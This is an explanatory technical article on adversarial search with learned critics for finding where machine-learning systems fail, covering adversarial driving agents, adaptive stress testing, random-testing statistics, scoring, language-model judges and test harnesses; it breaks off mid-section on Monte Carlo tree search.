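# Adversarial search with a learned critic for mapping where a machine-learning system performs well and badly

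## What the method does and why ordinary testing falls short

Adversarial search tests a machine-learning system by using another program, the adversary, to look for conditions under which the system performs badly. The adversary chooses each test from the condition space, the set of all conditions it may try. For a driving system, these might include road shape, friction, weather and the behaviour of other cars. The test harness sets up the chosen conditions, runs the system and gives the run a numerical score. A learned model called the critic uses the scores so far to predict how badly the system will do on tests that haven't been run. The adversary uses these predictions to choose the next test, so each choice is better informed than the last. After enough rounds, the tester has a collection of failures and, if the search has ranged widely enough, a rough map of where the system works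 and where it doesn't.

### A car that learns to cause collisions

In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden put two cars on a straight simulated highway. The car behind is the system under test, a neural network that controls its speed and aims to keep a headway of two seconds, where headway is the distance between the cars divided by the follower's speed. The adversary drives the car in front. Every 40 milliseconds it receives the follower's speed and acceleration, the difference in speed between the cars, and the headway, and then sets its own acceleration. The simulator moves both cars and the follower reacts. The harness then scores the step as one divided by the headway, which gives 0.5 at two seconds and 2 at half a second, with a cap of 100. A run lasts five minutes, or 7,500 steps, unless a collision ends it.

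At first the front car speeds up and brakes more or less at random, while the critic learns to predict the remaining score from the four numbers. The training algorithm makes braking more likely in situations similar to those where it led to a higher score than the critic predicted, and less likely where it led to a lower one.

Over hundreds of runs, this turned aimless driving into a recognisable trick. In one training run, the front car slowed sharply, sped up again, waited until the follower was accelerating hard to catch up, and then braked as hard as its limits allowed. The trick worked because the follower had a flaw that kept it accelerating whenever the headway was above two seconds, even if the car ahead was already braking and the difference in speed was large.

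Kuutti and colleagues used the adversary to test two followers, one trained by imitation and the other by trial and error. Both had completed ten hours of ordinary simulated driving, including emergency manoeuvres, without a collision. The imitation follower had seemed safer, since its headway never fell below 1.74 seconds while the other's fell to 1.11. But in 50,000 runs each against the adversary, the imitation follower collided 11,227 times and the other 16 times. All 16 of those collisions happened when the front car could drive faster than anything that follower had encountered in training.

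The comparison is uneven, though, because the hand-written manoeuvres were tested for ten hours and the adversary for more than 8,000. In the setting where collisions came soonest, the adversary needed 245 runs on average to cause its first one, which is about 20 hours of driving. A ten-hour adversarial test might well have found nothing either, and nobody ran the hand-written manoeuvres for 8,000 hours. The reversal between the two followers is better evidence, because both faced the same kind of adversary for the same number of runs. The 11,243 collisions in 100,000 runs do not imply an 11% crash rate in ordinary driving, because real drivers do not try to get hit from behind.

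### Reinforcement-learning terms, and two meanings of "critic"

The front car learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The *state* is what the program observes (here, the four numbers), the *action* is what it does next (an acceleration between −6 and +2 metres per second squared), and the *reward* is the number it receives afterwards. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. Here, the policy is a neural network that outputs a mean and a spread. The algorithm draws the acceleration from the bell curve they define, so the front car keeps trying variations on what has worked.

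A good action may pay off only many steps later, so the algorithm maximises the *return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$

Kuutti and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. If the follower stays at exactly two seconds for a long time, each step earns 0.5 and the return is 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. The *value network* estimates this return from the current state alone. Its estimate, V(s), is used to judge whether an action did better than expected. Suppose V(s) is 50, the front car brakes, the step earns 0.5, and the value network estimates 60 for the new state. The action's *advantage* is then 0.5 + 0.99 × 60 − 50 = 9.9. Because the advantage is positive, the algorithm raises the probability of braking in the original state. In practice, it sums the rewards over several steps before adding the value network's estimate,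 but the calculation has the same form.

A critic is a learned model that predicts how badly the system will do on a test that hasn't been run yet. One form is the value network in reinforcement learning, where researchers call the policy network the actor. Elsewhere, people use "critic" loosely for the whole automated searcher, including the adversary, because its job is to find fault, but the narrower meaning is more useful for anyone building a search.

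Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, built another kind of critic, which receives only the starting conditions of a run and returns the probability that the run will end in failure. The search draws a batch of starting conditions, runs the system on the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeats until something fails. Mathematically, this critic is still a value function, for an adversary that earns a reward of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. In practice, the search consults it once, before the run begins, whereas the front car's training algorithm consults its value network throughout. Software testers, including Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *DreamTest*, call this kind of predictor a surrogate model, because the search can query it in place of the system, which takes more resources to run.

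### Origins

The idea is older than deep learning; Alan Schultz and colleagues had published a version by 1992. In *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms* (1993), Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong tested the software controller of an autonomous vehicle in a simulator, using a genetic algorithm to choose combinations of faults. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate tests and breeds new ones from the most successful. In the 2010s the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, for naval test ranges, instead looked for places where a small change in the test flips the behaviour of an unmanned underwater vehicle. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), members of the validation team for ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions, used reinforcement learning to find the most likely ways for simulated aircraft to come dangerously close. Uesato and colleagues added the learned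 failure predictor in the same year, and Xu and colleagues have since replaced its single prediction with a learned model that simulates the whole run step by step.

### Performance envelopes and brittleness

Engineers have long tested complicated machines successfully without adversarial search, and the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses an aircraft to explain why. An aircraft has a performance envelope, the set of conditions in which it performs acceptably. A few limits on altitude, cruising speed and weather describe this envelope. Inside it, behaviour changes smoothly and fairly slowly, so a tester who has flown at 20,000 and 30,000 feet can infer something about 25,000. There are exceptions, but engineers know where to expect them. They know from physics that behaviour can change abruptly near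 the speed of sound, and from research on human conversation that a voice link's usefulness drops sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds.

Ordinary testing falls short for machine-learning systems for two reasons. The systems can be brittle, so that a very small change in the input produces a large change in the output, and in most cases no theory, physical or empirical, predicts where these abrupt changes will occur. Unacceptable performance can be scattered throughout the condition space, between conditions where the system does well, rather than only at the extremes, where a tester would think to look. Brittleness also makes tests hard to repeat. If the output depends on details too fine to reproduce, a tester who sets up "the same" test twice may get two different results, both valid.

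Brittleness undermines design of experiments, the standard statistical approach in which the tester picks a modest number of well-spaced test points and fits a curve or surface through the results. The fit assumes that the response is continuous between the points, and that the scatter observed at the points limits how wrong the interpolation can be. Neither assumption is safe for a brittle system. According to the Department of Defense, such designs tend to make a machine-learning system look more predictable than it is and to miss its worst behaviour. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the department's test office, states more generally that comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states is feasible only when testers can describe the envelope and interpolate within it.

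The guidebook therefore advises characterising average and worst-case performance separately, possibly by different methods. An average over well-chosen test points can be accurate yet miss a narrow region of failure that contains none of them. Design of experiments may still be adequate for estimating the average. For the worst case, the Department of Defense recommends sequential tests, in which each result decides the next test, to find failures "lurking between the design points of a traditional test plan". It calls the automated version search-based adversarial testing. The existing tools all require a simulated environment that has been accredited as a fair stand-in for the real one. In some cases, formal methods, which analyse the trained model mathematically, can instead compute a bound on its worst error.

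The phrase "performance envelope" has a second sense, which can cause confusion between teams. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses it for the conditions in which a system is *expected* to perform, which are defined before any testing. Testers have to measure the envelope of acceptable performance, and they most need to find conditions inside the expected envelope where the system's performance is unacceptable.

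### What random and grid testing cost

Random testing is the obvious alternative to search: draw conditions according to how often they occur in real use, run the system, count the failures. Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p) to the power N. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs that chance to be no more than 5%, which gives

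$N \ge \ln(0.05) / \ln(1 - p) \approx 3/p.$

A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the requirement rises to about 47,400 runs. Xu and colleagues note that one simulator run can take tens of seconds, so the last column below assumes 30 seconds a run on one machine.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed | Time at 30 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|
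| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10.4 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 2.8 years |

Running tests in parallel saves time in a simulator, but it helps less when tests need a physical car and a safety driver. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that its car was worth deploying, and about 300 million for 95% confidence, by the formula above. It would have to start again with each new version of the model.

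The same researchers ran into this problem in practice with a simulated humanoid trained to stay on its feet. The typical trained controller fell about once in 110,000 runs. Random testing would need more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more runs than it took to train the controller. Anyone who stopped testing at 50,000 runs would most likely have reported that the controller never falls.

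A grid is usually worse, although it looks more thorough. Ten conditions at ten levels each make ten billion combinations, and one machine taking 30 seconds per test would need about 9,500 years to run them all. Ten conditions is a modest number, since weather alone accounts for about that many, including temperature, humidity, cloud, rain, wind and sun angle. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system may meet billions to trillions of combinations.

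Even a completed grid can miss a large failure. Ten evenly spaced levels lie 11% of the range apart. If the system fails whenever one condition falls inside a band 5% wide, and the band lies between two levels, all ten billion tests pass. Random testing that draws every condition evenly across its range would hit the band once in 20 runs on average, and 59 runs would give a 95% chance of finding it. Random testing is therefore useful for finding common failures, although it is weak against rare ones.

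### Search and random testing compared

On the humanoid, the search guided by Uesato and colleagues' critic found a fall after a median of 33 runs, compared with 110,000 for random testing. This took six minutes of computing time instead of 77 hours, and the search was still 61 times faster when the 70 minutes spent training the critic were included. The saving depends on having records of the controller's own training, when it was worse and fell more often, because the critic learned from them. A developer already has those records. An outside tester who receives only the finished controller would have to train the critic on fresh runs, which should count toward the total number of runs used in the search.

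*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on an equal budget of 4,000 evaluations each. The adversary drives one car on a simulated two-lane highway and tries to provoke a collision with another. Its state is the position and velocity of both cars, and it has five actions: change lane left or right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. The reward grows as the gap shrinks below a safe distance. A collision brings a bonus of 30 if the adversary left the other car room to react, and a penalty otherwise. The reinforcement-learning adversary found more of these valid collisions than a genetic algorithm, which found more than random actions. The advantage depended on the reward, since an earlier reinforcement-learning adversary that was rewarded for any collision found fewer valid ones than the genetic algorithm.

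Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, asked how much random testing understates the worst case. They studied neural networks in which simulated optical hardware does part of the computing, and varied 32 small manufacturing and alignment imperfections, each within its permitted tolerance. In all 120 networks, the search found a permitted device with a larger error than any of 1,000 random ones, typically 1.6 times as large and at most 2.7 times. Because the search had used about 16,000 evaluations, the researchers gave random sampling the same number on 24 of the networks. The search still found a larger error on all 24, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3.

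The searches used evolutionary methods and gradients rather than a learned critic, so the result supports searching in general more than it supports critics. A much cruder method, testing random combinations of extreme tolerances, came within 10% of the search in 8 of the 24 networks, so it is worth trying before training anything.

In one engineering task, the output that mattered was the average pressure in a heat exchanger. For this output, 11 of 39 networks stayed within a 1% error limit on all 1,000 random devices but exceeded it on the device found by search. The random sample indicates that these networks exceed the limit on well under 1% of devices, and the search proves that such devices exist. According to Roy and colleagues, random testing estimates how often errors exceed a limit, while search gives a lower bound on how large they can get.

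## Defining the conditions, the score and the test harness

The worst result a search finds depends on which tests the tester allowed and how the harness scored them. The tester has to settle both before the first run, because changing either later can make the earlier runs useless.

A simulated pedestrian crossing illustrates these choices. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulates a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour (11.2 metres per second) while a pedestrian tries to cross. The car's sensors misreport the pedestrian's position and velocity, and its driving program must decide when to brake. At each step the adversary sets six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in measured position and velocity, each along and across the road. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous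 Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar crossing and, in one experiment, counts a run as a failure if the leading car comes within 0.5 metres of a pedestrian.

### Choosing conditions and ranges

A search can only find failures that depend on conditions it is allowed to vary. Koren and Kochenderfer's adversary could not change the road surface, so their search could not have found out whether the car brakes too late on ice.

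Testers often describe the conditions at three levels of detail, and *RoboVAST* (2026), a system for testing robots in simulation, uses the common names for them. An abstract scenario describes the situation, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a car. A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, such as a starting point 3 to 6 metres from the car's path and a walking speed of 0.5 to 2 metres per second. A concrete scenario has one value from each range, such as 4.2 metres and 1.1 metres per second. Each test is a concrete scenario from the condition space that the logical scenario defines.

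The range of each condition needs as much thought as the list of conditions. Corso and colleagues let each sensor error run from 0 to 1, so an error could push a reading in only one direction. If the car is most vulnerable to errors in the other direction, their search would have missed that weakness.

Text has no obvious ranges to search, so the tester has to define some. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tests in-car assistants that recommend restaurants and other venues. It describes each request by 13 features, which cover content (venue, cuisine, price, rating), style (politeness, slang) and speech-recognition errors, such as missing words. The features allow 11,664,000 combinations, and a second language model writes a sentence for each combination that the search tries. Two experts reviewed 50 of these sentences and judged 93.5% valid on average, so about one test in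 15 may not match the features that the search selected.

### Ruling out impossible combinations

Some combinations of conditions cannot occur even when each value is within its range, such as snow at 25 °C. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), the range of a single condition can be quite evident, but the links between conditions are almost impossible to define in advance when they depend on something as complex as weather. Simple links can be handled with a rule. For example, Sorokin and colleagues' program deletes the cuisine from a request to the in-car assistant when the request is for a car repair shop.

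Another option is to take the limits from recorded data, which can change the result greatly. Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, tested programs that decide how to route traffic through a computer network. Their search tool, LENS, looks for traffic demands on which a program routes much less than the best possible solution would, and moves any forbidden demand to the nearest permitted one. For a program built on a language model, the largest shortfall was 57.5% of the network's total capacity when demands had no realistic limits. It fell to 15.4% when neither a single demand nor the total could exceed the largest in the training data. For Teal, a routing program trained by reinforcement learning, the shortfall fell from 64.7% to 9.4% under input limits. Teal therefore looks like the worse program only when demands are unlimited,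 so a worst-case figure means little unless the condition space is published with it.

Limits on the test conditions are easy to defend when they come from the training data, but they can be too narrow. Kuutti and colleagues' car-following system, which learned by trial and error, crashed only when the car in front could exceed the speeds used in training. With limits taken from that training, the test would have missed every collision. It is safer to base the limits on the conditions the system will meet in use.

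Other rules concern the adversary's behaviour. Humeniuk and colleagues decide whether the adversary left the other car room to react by checking that it began its manoeuvre at a safe distance. When the adversary is ahead in the same lane and both cars can brake equally hard, this distance is

$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2a} + v_f \tau + d_{\min}$

where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading cars, $a$ is the maximum braking (5 metres per second squared), $\tau$ is the reaction time (0.2 seconds) and $d_{\min}$ is a 5-metre minimum gap. If the follower drives at 30 metres per second and the adversary at 25, the safe distance is 27.5 + 6 + 5 = 38.5 metres. A collision after the adversary cuts in 40 metres ahead counts against the follower, and one after a 20-metre cut-in does not. The reaction time matters a great deal here. With one second, which is closer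 to a human driver's, the safe distance would be 62.5 metres and the 40-metre collision would no longer count.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a framework for writing requirements for machine-learning systems, makes the same distinction in general terms. Valid failures occur under permitted conditions, and spurious failures occur outside the intended conditions of use. Spurious failures are worth keeping in the log because a rule that excludes them may turn out to be wrong.

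### Setting conditions once or throughout the run

The adversary can set the conditions before the run starts or keep changing them as the system responds. An image classifier takes one input and returns one output, so the adversary can only set the conditions beforehand. At the crossing, changing them during the run means choosing six numbers at each of 50 steps, or 300 numbers per run, which is a far larger space to search. But it lets the adversary exploit timing. In Kuutti and colleagues' work, the adversary chose when the front car braked, which it could not have done by setting only the starting speeds.

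A tester can also combine the two options. Humeniuk and colleagues first trained an adversary to act throughout the run and recorded the actions that led to valid failures. A genetic algorithm then varied the starting lanes, positions and speeds. In each new run, the harness replayed the recorded actions while the system under test responded afresh. On the same budget, this found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained adversary alone. A tester who already has failures from a step-by-step adversary can therefore use them to find more by changing how the runs begin.

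### Fixing the operating distribution

A tester can search for failures without knowing how common each condition is, but needs this information to calculate an overall failure rate. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats will report 86%. With Germany's ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the accuracy is 90.7%. Each figure is correct for its own mix, so the tester should choose the mix before seeing any results.

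Conditions depend on one another, so listing how often each one occurs is not enough. Suppose snow falls in 5% of driving hours and the temperature exceeds 20 °C in 25% of them. Drawing the two independently would put snow and warmth together in one test out of 80. A full table of joint probabilities would capture such dependencies, but it soon becomes too large to maintain. In Wiesbrock's method, the tester gives the frequency of each condition alone and a formula for each dependency, and an algorithm computes the joint distribution from these.

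### Pass/fail and continuous scores

Suppose that in three runs at the crossing, the car's closest gap to the pedestrian is 4.0, 1.2 and 0.6 metres. All three runs pass a 0.5-metre limit, so a pass/fail score gives the critic no difference to learn from and the adversary no basis for choosing among them. A continuous score shows that the third run came close to failing and that similar tests deserve more attention.

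The table adds a fourth run that fails. The last column gives each run's reward under Corso and colleagues' basic method, which is 0 for a failure and otherwise −10,000 minus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the run. The rewards are calculated as if each run ended when the gap was smallest, and they leave out a penalty for unlikely actions.

| Closest gap | Pass/fail | Margin above the limit | Reward to the adversary |
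|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | pass | 3.5 m | −14,000 |
| 1.2 m | pass | 0.7 m | −11,200 |
| 0.6 m | pass | 0.1 m | −10,600 |
| 0.3 m | fail | −0.2 m | 0 |

The reward rises as the gap shrinks, then jumps at the limit, so a failure always earns more than a near miss. But measuring the distance at the end of the run can mislead the search. If the car passes the pedestrian at 0.6 metres and drives on for two seconds, it finishes about 22 metres away and the reward is about −32,000. A car that stops 4 metres short gets a much higher reward, although the near miss was more dangerous. The smallest gap during the run is a better measure.

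The margin column uses the smallest gap. Signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time, produces such margins automatically. For the rule "the gap always exceeds 0.5 metres", the margin is the smallest value of the gap minus 0.5 over the whole run. A positive margin means the system met the rule, and a negative margin means it broke the rule. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the usual search for failures with this score, which looks for the conditions that make the margin as small as possible. When a requirement has several parts, the overall margin is the smallest of the parts' margins, so the tester has to put those margins on a common scale. Otherwise the calculation could compare metres with metres per second squared.

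Even a simple limit needs exact wording. Corso and colleagues define a failure as a longitudinal or lateral separation below 0.5 metres. Taken literally, this counts a pedestrian standing 15 metres directly ahead of the car as a failure, because the lateral separation is zero. They presumably meant that both separations must be small. The time step also matters. Two of Koren and Kochenderfer's three scenarios use a step of a tenth of a second, in which the car travels 1.1 metres at 11.2 metres per second. A harness that checks the gap only once per step can therefore miss a moment when the gap is below 0.5 metres.

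A continuous score helps most when the adversary learns by reinforcement. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) reports that a distance term can speed up training significantly, because it encourages the adversary to move the pedestrian towards the car early on. Koren and Kochenderfer ran three search methods with such a term, and all three found failures quickly. Without it, their deep reinforcement-learning adversary found none in 100 iterations. The other two methods, which explore a branching tree of possible runs, still found failures without the term, although only one of them did when the number of steps doubled. The term was not the only difference between the runs, because the pedestrian also started 2 metres further away in those without it, and in the easier scenario average behaviour already led to a collision.

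The same distance term can also lead the search toward uninteresting failures. In a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, Corso and colleagues' basic method returned 25 failures, all caused by a pedestrian, typically one who walked up to a car that had already stopped. When they added a reward for failures unlike those already found, the 25 included 4 in which the car came too close to a pedestrian and 6 in which one car came too close to the other. In a separate experiment, they replaced the distance with the fraction of the run in which the car broke safe-driving rules. In most of the resulting collisions, the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

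### Fixed limits and reference solutions

A score can compare the system with a fixed limit or with the best possible result. Suppose a network can carry 100 units of traffic. If the adversary demands 300 units and the system routes 95, 205 units go undelivered, but the system is only 5 units short of the best possible result. If the adversary demands 90 units and the system routes 40, only 50 go undelivered, but a perfect program would have delivered them all, so the shortfall is also 50. An adversary that maximises undelivered traffic will choose the first test, which shows only that networks can be overloaded. One that maximises the shortfall from the best possible result will choose the second.

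Alizadeh and colleagues score how far the system's result falls short of the best solution. On a program that assigns jobs to graphics processors, the largest shortfall in the ordinary test set was 4 units of throughput, but their search found shortfalls above 100 even though it had to stay close to the training data. The harness must also compute the best solution for each test it scores, which can be slow, and many tasks have no known best solution. For driving, Humeniuk and colleagues' safe-distance rule is a rough substitute based on whether the following car had room to stop.

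The shortfall can also hide harm. If even a perfect driver would have hit the pedestrian, the shortfall is zero although the pedestrian is injured. It makes sense for a safety test to record both the harm and the shortfall, and to use the shortfall to guide the search.

### When the scorer is itself a model

Testers often have a language model score written answers because their quality can't be measured directly. Sorokin and colleagues checked several such judges against labelled answers using F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect judge. They chose GPT-4o mini, which reached 0.79 on whether answers were safe and 0.71 on whether the in-car assistant's replies were good. The second figure comes from only 30 replies, and the ten people who rated them sometimes disagreed. On whether a reply was too wordy, their agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 0 is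 the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

A judge that does well on pass/fail judgements can do poorly on continuous scores. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest F1 for pass/fail safety judgements, 0.80, but only 0.40 when it had to give a score between 0 and 1. A tester who plans to guide a search with continuous scores needs to check the judge on those.

When true failures are rare, a judge with modest error rates can still report mostly false ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are bad, and the judge flags 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. It flags 45 bad answers and 95 good ones, so about two thirds of the reported failures are false. A search can make this worse because it looks for anything that scores badly, including good answers that the judge scores wrongly. Sorokin and colleagues used a continuous judgement during their safety search and a separate pass/fail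 judgement afterwards, but GPT-4o mini made both, so the second may well have repeated the first one's mistakes. A different model, or a person checking a random sample of the reported failures, would be a stronger test.

Giving the model less to judge also helps. The in-car assistant returns a structured record of each venue, so Sorokin and colleagues' program compares the cuisine, price and rating directly with the request. The language model judges only the wording of the reply. Its score is a weighted sum of relevance (0.55), directness (0.30) and whether the reply offers a next step (0.15), and any reply that scores below 0.75 counts as a failure. If the wordiest replies get 0 for directness, a fully relevant reply that offers a next step scores 0.70 and fails for being long-winded. The people who will use the results should decide before the search starts whether such a reply should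 count as a failure.

### What the harness must do

Ordinary evaluation harnesses run a model on a set of tests and report how well it did. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) surveys 57 of them, selected by looking for software that runs models, computes metrics or reports results. An adversarial search needs a harness that does more, because the search chooses each test based on earlier scores and the run that matters may be one in thousands.

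Koren and Kochenderfer's method requires the simulator to provide three functions. The first resets it to a given starting state. The second advances it by one step using the action the adversary chose, and returns the probability of that action and whether a failure has occurred. The third checks whether the run is over. The reset must clear everything left over from the previous run. If an assistant being tested remembers the previous conversation, the score of one test depends on the test before it, and the critic will learn patterns that don't exist.

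A simulator may use random numbers for sensor noise or traffic, and a model may use them to choose its output. The harness should set the seed, the number from which a program generates its random sequence, so that the same test gives the same result and the tester can replay a failure. Changing the seed shows whether the failure depends on the conditions or on luck. At the crossing, the adversary itself chooses the sensor errors, so these errors are part of the test. Koren and Kochenderfer can then return to any point in a run by repeating the recorded actions from the start, without access to the simulator's internal state.

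A tester often cannot control the seed of a language model that another company hosts. Sorokin and colleagues repeated their searches and averaged the results, which makes the totals steadier but does not make individual failures repeatable. To check one failure, the harness can send the same request ten times and record how often the system fails.

The test harness should record each run's conditions, seed, actions, outputs and score. The Department of Defense lists rapid configuration changes among the difficulties of testing AI systems, so the record should also identify the versions of the system, simulator and scorer. It should include raw measurements so that testers can rescore a run if the criteria change. For example, if the log holds the gap at every step and the limit later rises from 0.5 to 0.75 metres, the tester can reclassify the 0.6-metre run as a failure without running it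 again.

### The Virginia Tech harness

*Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes a general harness designed at Virginia Tech for the US Department of Defense. It connects a trained model, test data and evaluation software. The user supplies the model and data, and can add custom evaluation software. The model can stay on its owner's computer and answer queries over a network, which keeps its internals private. The design has seven requirements, and a search could use each of them.

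| Requirement | What the harness must do | Use in a search |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software | Communicate over a network with programs in common languages | Lets the adversary and the system run on different machines |
| 2. Reading data | Read common file formats and databases | Loads existing tests as starting points |
| 3. Handling data | Store, split and sample data sets | Sets tests aside for checking the critic |
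| 4. Querying models | Send the model one example and receive its output | Runs each new test |
| 5. Metrics | Compute common measures for classification and regression | Provides a basis for the score |
| 6. Outside software | Exchange structured data with the user's own evaluation software | Connects the adversary and critic |
| 7. Dashboard | Let the user control the harness and see results | Shows failures as they appear |

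None of the seven items on the list covers random seeds, resetting a simulator or replaying a run, so a tester who uses the list for a search should add all three.

The prototype is much simpler than the design. It loads a model and a data set built with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and compares the predicted labels with the true ones. It evaluates a fixed data set and does not search.

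A search could use the same project's signal generator, PY-WASPGEN, which creates artificial radio signals from short descriptions of their centre frequency, bandwidth, start time, duration and type. Users can write these descriptions by hand, so an adversary could write them too, and the harness could then generate each signal, query the model and score its answer. Freeman and colleagues did not build this loop, but they consider a harness for standard models such as classifiers fairly straightforward to engineer. They think generative AI and larger systems containing AI need more research.

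### Gimitest

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool of the same name that runs step-by-step tests of policies trained by reinforcement learning. The usual simulators for such policies have a *reset* function, which starts a new run, and a *step* function, which carries out an action and returns the next observation and reward. Gimitest wraps both functions so that the tester's own code runs before and after every call. Code around *reset* can set the starting conditions, while code around *step* can change the physics, falsify what the policy observes or check for a failure. The tester does not have to rewrite the simulator or the policy. A separate logger stores each run and step and can reload them later.

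The tool supports three kinds of test. Search-based testing looks for starting conditions that make the policy fail. Adversarial testing alters the policy's observations during the run. Metamorphic testing is for cases where the right answer is unknown but the tester knows how a change in the test should affect the result. For example, making a task easier should not turn success into failure.

Gross and colleagues demonstrated search-based testing on Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the policy lands a spacecraft. They fixed the terrain and varied only the initial horizontal and vertical forces, each between −1,000 and 1,000. A run failed if the craft crashed or left the screen. The policy landed safely from most starting forces. An evolutionary search and a fuzzer, which keeps altering the inputs that have revealed weaknesses, both found specific clusters of failures. Under random testing,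 the policy instead appeared especially unsafe when the initial force pushed the craft down and to the right. A failure map can therefore depend on the search method as well as the system.

For adversarial testing, they used Mountain Car, in which a car must build up enough momentum to climb out of a valley. They used the policy's internals to calculate misleading observations. Most of those that changed the policy's action came near the start or while the car was gathering momentum. For metamorphic testing, they used Cart Pole, in which the policy moves a cart to balance a pole. They found more than 100 cases in which the policy balanced the pole from one starting angle but failed from an easier one, with the pole closer to upright. They also tested policies for two multiplayer games, Connect Four and Waterworld.

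These demonstrations show that one interface can support very different tests. They are weaker evidence about which search method to use, because Gross and colleagues do not report how many runs each method needed to find failures. Gimitest cannot yet run tests in parallel, and its developers have not studied it with separate simulators such as CARLA, which is widely used for self-driving cars.

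## Training an adversary to disturb a system step by step

Almost any system will fail if its surroundings are hostile enough. An oncoming driver who swerves across the road at the last moment will hit even a faultless self-driving car, and the car's developers learn little from a search that returns this collision. In adaptive stress testing, the adversary must cause a failure using the most likely disturbances it can. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes this task from finding any failure at all and from estimating how often the system fails, which needs other methods.

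### Disturbances as actions

The method treats a test as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the present choice. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the state covers the whole simulator, including the system under test and its surroundings. The action is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another driver's turn. The simulator applies the disturbance, the system reacts, and the simulation advances one step. The system's own decisions don't count as actions, because the adversary is the learner and the system is part of its environment.

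The tester also supplies a disturbance model, p(x | s), which gives the probability of each disturbance x in each state s. If the simulator has no other source of chance, the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its disturbances. The adversary looks for the largest product among the runs that end in failure. Reinforcement learning maximises sums rather than products, so the reward uses logarithms:

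- At each step before the end, the adversary receives log p(x | s).
- If the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus, $R_E$.
- If the run ends without a failure, it receives −d, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing.

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so each disturbance has a cost, and an improbable one costs more. Adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the product:

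$\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n = \log(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)$

All failing runs earn the same bonus, so the one with the largest sum also has the largest product. This follows because the logarithm increases with its input (the paper appeals to its convexity, but the logarithm is concave) and the discount factor is 1. With a smaller factor, later disturbances would count less than earlier ones, and the run with the largest sum might not have the largest product.

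The table compares three short runs, using natural logarithms and a bonus of 100.

| Run | Disturbance probabilities | Product | Sum of logarithms | Ending | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.001 | −6.91 | Failure | 93.09 |
| B | 0.001, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.00081 | −7.12 | Failure | 92.88 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.32 | Misses failure by 5 | −5.32 |

The adversary ranks A above B, although two of B's three steps are quite ordinary. C is by far the most probable run but comes last because nothing went wrong in it. With a bonus of zero, A would earn −6.91 and C −5.32, so the search would return a run without a failure. The gap between the bonus and the penalty for a safe run must therefore be larger than any advantage in log-probability that a safe run could have.

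The reward does not depend on how bad a failure is. Once the adversary has found a failure, it is rewarded only for making that failure more likely, even if a slightly less likely run would have ended much worse.

### Monte Carlo tree search with random seeds

The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden memory. The validation team could not read, save or restore the simulator's full state, so they controlled the random seed instead. If every random quantity in the simulator comes from one generator, using the seeds 17, 4 and 92 for the first three steps always produces the same disturbances and leads to the same situation. The search can therefore identify a situation by its list of seeds and return to it by replaying the list.

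Monte Carlo tree search builds a branching tree of these lists. A run starts at the root and follows seeds that the search has tried before. At each branch, the search picks the seed with the highest value of

$Q + c \sqrt{\ln N / n}$

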